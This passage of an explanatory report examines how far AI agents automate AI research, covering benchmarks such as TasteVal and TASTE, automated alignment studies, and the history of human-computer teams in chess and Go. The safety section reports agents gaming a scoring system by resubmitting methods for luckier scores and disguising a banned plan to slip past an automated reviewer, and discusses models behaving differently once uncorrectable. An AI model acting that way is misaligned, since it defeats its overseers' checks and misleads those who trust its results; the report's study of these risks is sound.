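OpenAI had published similar data in September. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The agents' work was mostly coding, running evaluations and fixing infrastructure, with little high-level planning. The Rundown AI adds that the September success charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could make the agents look more successful than they were if most of those tasks failed.

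Other figures measure activity, which is easier to count than progress. In October agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before. The median researcher's use would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, and the heaviest users' about $23,000. Experiments per researcher hit a record in August, but the company also had more computing power by then, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

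Opinions are weaker evidence than measurements. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had concluded that a similar staff survey at Anthropic provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of giving calibrated answers to such questions.

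In an assessment published on 5 November, METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, a rate near 1.9 is what one would expect if agents were doing a large part of the work and people were still doing the rest.

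OpenAI's interviews with its staff are the most direct evidence on Klainerman's forecast. Staff complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", and they credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. It is unclear how much Codex contributed, but a year earlier hardly anyone would have credited an agent with such ideas.

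### Anything with a definite test

Eliezer Yudkowsky's worry about the Riemann proof suggests another way to divide research, by whether its results can be tested. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the proof's methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test", including better AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the stockpile is not an immediate danger, but the same process might enrich uranium further.

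Physicists know exactly how to get from 15% to 90%, but nobody knows how far success at proofs carries over to other work. Lean checks a proof correctly in minutes, while testing a new training method takes hours of computing and gives a noisy score. Having a test is also not enough. Anyone can measure whether inference code is correct and fast, yet OpenAI's agents failed at writing it three times out of four. Yudkowsky's claim is better read as a prediction about what training will fix.

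*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), from P-Zero Research, makes a fair comparison between models and people on part of AI research, which laboratory science lacks. It describes research taste as the ability to choose problems, design experiments and interpret results, and measures the last two by setting the problems in advance. The eight tasks were open-ended, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The contestant, either a model or a human expert, described each experiment in words. One AI model then wrote the code for all contestants, ran the experiment on a single chip and reported the result. Every attempt had 40 hours of chip time. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and they were not allowed to use AI for ideas. At least two of them tried each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

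The score is a ratio of computing times. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing time to reach a result and a model needs 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The leading models' scores have doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, measured without regard to computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration.

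This efficiency matters to Good's loop because it has the same effect as faster chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into an existing forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, its probability that improving taste alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive, and it assumes that the recent trend continues and that eight tasks represent frontier research. They also chose tasks that give quick, checkable feedback, and they supplied the problems. The result is strong evidence for Yudkowsky's claim, at least on this scale, but no evidence that models can choose what to work on.

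### Ten failures that agents could measure

Safety research includes both testable and untestable work, and of two studies published in August 2026, one examined each kind. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents try to reduce ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, hallucination and sycophancy (deferring to whatever the user believes), and all ten already had public benchmarks.

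Five agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on a fault. An agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score and posted the result where the others could read it. This went on for up to 48 hours. For each benchmark the software calculated

c = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline),

the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. It then took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. A method that achieved 40% on one of two benchmarks and 10% on the other would get √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%, while a method that did nothing on one of them would get zero. This stops an agent from winning by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

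For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The contest was uneven because the people never saw a score for their ideas, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflated its score somewhat. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. TasteVal is better evidence that models beat experts, because both sides could learn from each experiment.

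A second finding, which is harder to dismiss, is that the agents did about as well when they chose their own direction as when they started from one of the human ideas, with thirty runs of each. The researchers detected no benefit from expert guidance on these problems.

They also tried a version closer to Good's loop, in which a model works on its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on a behavioural audit of the ten faults, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

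### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

Much safety research has no such score. For example, nobody can look up whether a plan for detecting deception in future models will turn out to matter. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore used experts' opinions as the standard. The team started with 93 human-written proposals for an Anthropic research programme, had Claude work out the question behind each one, and added some questions of their own. Claude then wrote new proposals to answer the questions. Safety researchers scored these from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

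Another expert would agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, or on about 55 of 92 pairs. Guessing would average 46 and would do as well as the model or better about one time in twenty. Almost all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. The test used so few pairs that each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, which is too much to rank the models reliably.

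TasteVal gives a contestant a score after every experiment, so a bad first guess wastes some computing time. Despite its similar name, TASTE gives a model only two documents to compare, and its first guess is its final answer.

TASTE measures whether models agree with experts, who can be wrong, so a model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks whenever it noticed something they had missed. Models may also have a specific fault in comparing proposals that answer the same question. Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it agreed with them on only about four of the remaining 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models attach too much weight to how directly each one answers it. Developers could probably correct this through training,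 and Baig and colleagues expect future models to close the gap.

People are not very good at this either. Before they discussed the proposals, the experts agreed with one another only 53% of the time. The 77% figure includes only confident experts and clear differences. People have a modest lead over AI in untestable research, but both are unreliable, and part of the lead comes from people having set the standard.

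### Who checks what has no test

If this pattern lasts, machines will lead in making AI more capable before they lead in making it safe, because speed, cost and benchmark scores are easy to measure. Chen and colleagues expect this imbalance to harm safety. The most important faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each test slow, so safety could fall behind capability even if it keeps improving. People would then have to judge more and more work that they cannot check, and they would judge it no faster than before.

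People could keep control by writing the tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. This gives people real power, because the agents pursue whatever the benchmark rewards, but it also lets agents exploit any gap in the benchmark. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. In some, it tried to disguise a banned plan so that the automated reviewer would approve it. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

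A test can also mislead when nobody cheats. METR's *Research Update* (2025) found that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the automated tests on 38% of a set of real software tasks. When people reviewed a sample of its work, they found none of it usable as it stood.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Davidsen Buhl, Pfau and Irving worry most about work that cannot be tested. Safety research includes vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Even if AI agents do not sabotage the research and honestly do their best, their conclusions could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then release a dangerous model, confident that it was safe. Failing to find a solution would be less harmful, because people would know about the failure.

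Work that cannot be tested now can become testable. Deception in language models had no benchmark until researchers built one, and then AI agents could work on the problem. Chen and colleagues propose automating this step, either by turning a few examples of a new fault into a reliable test, or by training a model on past generations of models to predict which faults the next one will have. Each success would help safety research catch up, and would also make more of it the kind of work in which machines lead.

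Some questions will be hard to test for a long time. One is whether a system that behaves well while people can correct it would still behave well once they could not. Nobody can safely test this in advance, and people can't predict the answer any better than a machine can. The reasons to leave the decision with people are that they would have to live with a mistake and that a model judging its own successor might have an interest in the outcome. Good's condition, that the machine tells people how to control it, raises the same difficulty, because they would need some way to check its advice.

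One response is to slow down. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, just as the company was describing how much AI had sped up its own research (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). A slowdown would give researchers time to build tests for more of the dangers, but it would not by itself improve their judgement on questions that cannot be tested.

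## How long does human help improve a machine's work?

Many researchers accept that AI will outdo any person working alone, but they expect a person with an AI to keep beating an AI by itself, because the person and the AI each notice things the other misses. Chess players have tested this idea in public for almost thirty years, and their results are the best record of how long human help keeps improving a machine's work.

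### Chess with a computer partner

On 11 May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Kasparov then promoted a form of chess in which both players could consult a computer. According to Ozymandias (2019), a competitor who posted a history of these events on a forum, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov this way in León, Spain, in June 1998, and other grandmasters followed until 2002. Eight "freestyle" tournaments between May 2005 and April 2008 offered $132,000 in prizes and allowed teams with any combination of people and programs.

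At first, human help clearly mattered in computer chess. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that in 2005 Hydra, a chess supercomputer, failed to qualify for the later rounds. One unaided computer did qualify, but a grandmaster with a weaker machine outclassed it. The winners were two modestly rated amateurs from New England, who tell their story in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*. Kasparov concluded in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that a weak player who used computers well could beat a strong player who used them less well.

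Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, found the same pattern among 112 chess players up to 2017. In ordinary games, a player rated 183 points (one standard deviation) higher than another was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. When both sides had a computer, the players' own strength made almost no difference. Some people were consistently better at working with computers, but this skill was unrelated, or negatively related, to how well they played alone. If the same is true of research, the best mathematicians might not be the best partners for an AI.

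The advantage of having a human partner shrank as chess programs improved. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) describes a 32-processor machine that, playing without human help, came first among 112 entrants in a qualifying stage. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that the machine finished only sixth in the final, which a team led by a chess programmer won.

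In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a later chess program to evaluate 850 performances from the eight freestyle events and a similar number by computers alone. Human-computer teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the move the program rated best. But their average error was slightly larger than that of the computers, some of which had more time to compute.

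A human-led team still won a 30-player event in 2014, but by 2017 the advantage had almost gone. Ozymandias calculated ratings for a $20,000 tournament before it ended, in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. Among entrants who had played most of their games, the best computer was rated 11 points above the best team, so it should score about 51.6% against that team. After the event, in *$20,000 ICUC*, Ozymandias still thought teams were slightly stronger, but called the choice to play as a team "more a question of style than one of strength". So few games had a winner that a mouse slip could decide a player's final place.

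### Ninety-three draws in a hundred

The longest run of data comes from correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move and may use any program. CCLA, an American correspondence league, publishes the results of the world championship finals up to 2022, and *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) gives those of the next final.

| Final | Years | Games counted | Share drawn |
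|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 85 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 120 | 43% |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 120 | 36% |
| 20th | 2004–11 | 105 | 68% |
| 25th | 2009–13 | 120 | 75% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 136 | 93% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 136 | 93% |

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final in 2022, insisted that people still made a difference. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he calls his new ideas "human inspired and directed". In another paper, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he describes a winning move he prepared in 2017 that the programs had missed, but says that programs based on neural networks have since changed everything. In the 2022 final, he spent 37 moves forcing an opponent to push one pawn. The next step of his plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules count as a draw, so he tried something else, and the game was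 still drawn.

The blog post *Stockfish vs. Stockfish* (2023) excludes the games of a player who withdrew and a level game that somebody resigned. Of the 119 games left, three had a winner, and two of those were decided by a one-move blunder. One of the blunders gave Edwards a win, which he puts down to a clerical error. In the next final, all ten wins came because a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov, died during the event. Ten players shared the title. The organisers could not find 17 qualified people willing to play in the following final, so they started it with 15.

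Koberda and Kontorovich attribute the end of centaur chess to people overruling the computer and losing. The correspondence results suggest instead that it ended because almost every game was drawn. Chess is probably a draw when neither side makes a serious mistake, so once programs rarely made one, even a brilliant human partner could do little to improve their play. Human help was valuable for about ten years after Kasparov's defeat, but its benefit was small after twenty years and too small to detect after twenty-five.

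### Go after AlphaGo

Go had almost no period in which human help improved a machine's play. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. In May 2017 a team of five leading professionals, consulting one another, lost to AlphaGo. That October DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. Human games were no longer needed even as training material.

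Human Go players learned from the machines. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a modern program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo. Players also tried new moves more often, and those moves tended to be good. But they were still far weaker than the programs. Lee retired in 2019, saying AI could not be defeated.

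Superhuman Go programs can also have strange weaknesses. In 2022 researchers trained a program that beat KataGo, one of the strongest, by luring it into losing a large group of stones that it wrongly judged safe. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a leading program without a computer's help during play. This suggests that people may be able to correct a machine that is usually much better than they are, although in this case another machine found the weakness.

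### How far research resembles a game

Finding a proof of a stated conjecture has a lot in common with playing chess or Go. The outcome is definite, a program can check it, and a machine can practise alone and search far more possibilities than a person can.

But chess has one goal and fixed rules, while a mathematician can suggest a better question or a new definition, as Galois did with groups. Mathematics also has no equivalent of a draw. There is always another theorem to prove, so a human partner always has something to improve. Finally, a chess player cannot take back a bad move, but a mathematician's bad idea wastes only the computing time that agents spend on it, because a proof assistant rejects false proofs.

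These differences should make human help last longer in research than in chess, but faster training could shorten it. During the years of centaur chess, programmers improved their programs largely by hand, whereas AlphaGo improved by practice. Language models also practise on mathematics that a program can check, so for finding proofs, the short partnership between humans and programs in Go may be the better guide. We can learn little from either game about choosing problems or inventing definitions, because players do neither.

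### Experiments on human-AI teams

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, all published between 2020 and mid-2023 and comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

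When people did better than the AI on their own, combining the two improved results by about 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did better, adding a person worsened them by about 0.54. For example, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time and an AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but the combination scored 69%. People judging the reviews could not tell when to overrule the AI, so they sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

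Most of these experiments involved choosing between fixed options. Teams did significantly better in the few that involved creating something, such as text or images, though their average gain over the better partner working alone was small and uncertain. All the experiments used systems that are now very old.

Later trials with doctors fit the pattern. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored about the same as those who could not, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points above the doctors without it. In a second trial, published in 2025, GPT-4 helped doctors make decisions about treatment, but doctors using it did no better than GPT-4 alone.

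Research differs from these tasks because a team can often check its answer. A doctor who wrongly overrules a model may never find out, while the proof checker Lean would reject the mathematician's mistake within minutes. The losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found should therefore be smaller in mathematics and larger in research that nobody can check quickly.

### What an expert guide was worth in 2026

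Many mathematicians still used AI as an assistant in the summer of 2026. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, told Understanding AI that he forms a picture of a project and its methods before asking an AI to fill in the details. He wants it to work on his ideas, not replace them. His account shows that AI helps mathematicians, but not whether their involvement improves the AI's work.

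The amount of human help varied widely among the year's results. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession* describes how Dmitry Rybin, a start-up founder, asked ChatGPT to "do a breakthrough" on a hypothesis about flows through networks. Each time it failed, he told it to keep going, and it eventually found a counterexample. Alpöge, by contrast, chose the approach for the Riemann proof. Repeated prompting like Rybin's might have worked there too, with enough time and computing, or it might never have succeeded.

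An experiment could measure how much human help adds by randomly dividing a few hundred open problems of similar difficulty into three groups. Agents would work on the first group alone, the second with somebody who only types "keep going", and the third with an expert in the field, using the same amount of computing in each case. Comparing the second and third groups would show what expertise adds beyond persistence, which software can easily supply.

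Suppose an unaided run solves a problem with probability p, and a run guided by a person solves it with probability g. On average the problem takes 1/p unaided runs or 1/g guided ones, so guidance helps as much as having g/p times the computing. If p is 1% and g is 5%, guidance cuts the average from 100 runs to 20, which saves $800,000 at $10,000 a run. If the price of computing falls to a tenth, the same guidance saves only $80,000, so there is less reason to wait for it.

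If p is zero and g is not, no amount of computing can replace the expert. The Solved Axiom rules out only this case, so AI could satisfy the axiom even if an expert's guidance still cut the computing needed by a factor of a million.

Anthropic could run a small version of this test on the Riemann hypothesis. It would need the model that Alpöge used, without internet access, so that the model could not look up the proof. Some groups of agents would get his opening ideas, and others would get only the statement of the hypothesis. The unaided groups might fail just because the budget was too small, but the test would still be better evidence than anyone has now. The closest existing measurement is the August study in which agents fixed faults in small AI models about as well with their own ideas as with human ones. The agents could get scores quickly on those problems, which probably made expert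 advice less valuable.

People also help after an AI has finished. In August OpenAI's model constructed a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that no finite one can approximate. This closed a gap between two papers that Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom had published in 2016 and 2019. Kun and Thom quickly wrote a follow-up that simplified the result and built on it. Thom told The Washington Post that the new concepts had emerged from people's work on the proof, "So it's not yet the AI that does it". Nobody has reported testing this by giving agents the same proof and asking them to do what Kun and Thom did.

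### Moving to whatever machines cannot do

If human help stops improving one kind of work, people could move to another, as Jordan Ellenberg and Yu Deng expect mathematicians to do. In a 2014 book that Understanding AI quotes, Ellenberg compares mathematicians to "action heroes outracing a fireball".

*Navigating the AI Crisis* (Aougab, 2026) gives an earlier example. By about 2000, computer algebra programs could do many calculations that would once have been a reasonable contribution to mathematics. People still learned to solve integrals, but they no longer had to do all of them by hand, which freed them to ask different questions.

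This strategy works only if there are tasks that machines can't do yet and people have time to learn them before machines do. Kontorovich estimates that absorbing a deep piece of mathematics takes three to five years, while AI went from olympiad problems to famous conjectures in less than a year and a half. Even if there were always something left for humans, it might not last long enough to build a career on. A student could start learning whatever AI was worst at and find, on finishing, that AI had become better at it.

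Even if machines did all of the work better, people could still add a little while computing was scarce. When every chip is busy on a hard problem, a person who writes a passable explanation of an old theorem frees some computing for a new one. But nobody would pay more for the explanation than the computing would have cost, and that price keeps falling. Ellenberg allowed for this case when he said he expected mathematics to be fine unless machines completely surpassed human minds.

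Aougab argues that if mathematics includes human beings talking to one another about mathematics, then by definition AI cannot be better than humans at that part of it. The argument is principled, but it applies only to the conversation. The people talking might be discussing theorems that machines had found, stated and explained.

### Experts in a solved world

Koberda and Kontorovich don't rely on machines having limits. They grant the Solved Axiom, including the wider form in which AI is also better at explaining its results and choosing what to study, and ask whether anyone would still want human experts. Kontorovich's argument runs as follows:

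1. People who can think deeply for long periods have richer lives, on the whole. "Richer" does not have to mean wealthier. (This is the Value Axiom.)
2. Studying pure mathematics is one of the best ways to learn to think like this. (Training Axiom)
3. On the whole, people who want to learn deep mathematics want to learn it from other people. (Learning Axiom)
4. People will therefore want human experts in mathematics, even if the Solved Axiom is true. (Expertise Demand Theorem)
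5. Those experts have to come from somewhere, so people will also want to train as experts. (Training Demand Theorem)

For the second step, Kontorovich cites Abraham Lincoln, who studied Euclid to learn what it means to demonstrate something. His main evidence for the third is that children disliked remote lessons during the COVID-19 pandemic, even with live human teachers on the screen. He also mentions the disappointing record of online university courses. The argument assumes that people will notice what is good for them. Kontorovich compares the situation to learning times tables after the invention of calculators. He expects universities that keep their mathematicians to do visibly better over the years, even if governments, companies and charities stop paying for mathematical research.

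The first three steps don't depend on what AI can prove, so a better theorem-prover would not weaken the conclusion, though an AI that was a better teacher or companion might. Koberda asks why an AI that can solve everything could not also learn to "hack" people's social instincts and become better company than almost any human. Remote lessons are weak evidence against this, because the children were separated from their friends as well as their teacher.

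Koberda also doubts that the first step fits well with the Solved Axiom. If AI has already found every path through mathematics, people might prefer to develop their minds in some less frustrating way. He would start instead from the principle that humans must keep enough deep understanding to judge what machines produce. Kontorovich accepts this principle because the Value Axiom would follow from it. But a principle about what people ought to do doesn't establish the theorem's prediction about what they will want, since people often fail to pay for things they ought to have.

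He worries most about an irreparable break in training. He mentions reports that the University of Chicago considered replacing much of its language teaching with ChatGPT, though it apparently did not go ahead. If many universities did this with mathematics teaching, the field could lose expertise, as Gowers fears. Litt, though hopeful about the library of proofs, described a similar worst case to The Washington Post. He considers it unlikely but wants mathematicians to act.

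The theorem also doesn't determine how many experts people will want. Kontorovich hopes there will be more mathematicians than there are today, but he does not try to derive this. He expects universities to hire people who know a lot of difficult mathematics and can answer questions about it aloud, a test much like the one Tao proposes for authors. These experts would have real work, but they would be teaching a subject in which AI made the discoveries.

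Chess players are already in this position. On 24 November 2026, Javokhir Sindarov and Gukesh Dommaraju began a match for the world championship. A program on a phone would beat either of them, but the public still wants to see what people can do by themselves, and the players may not use computers during the games. Chess Mail reports that former world champion Viswanathan Anand joined the commentary on the first game. The correspondence world championship allows computers, and its organisers struggle to fill the final. Demand for mathematicians may likewise hold up best in teaching, where a person's own thinking is the point, and fall fastest where the customer only wants the answer.
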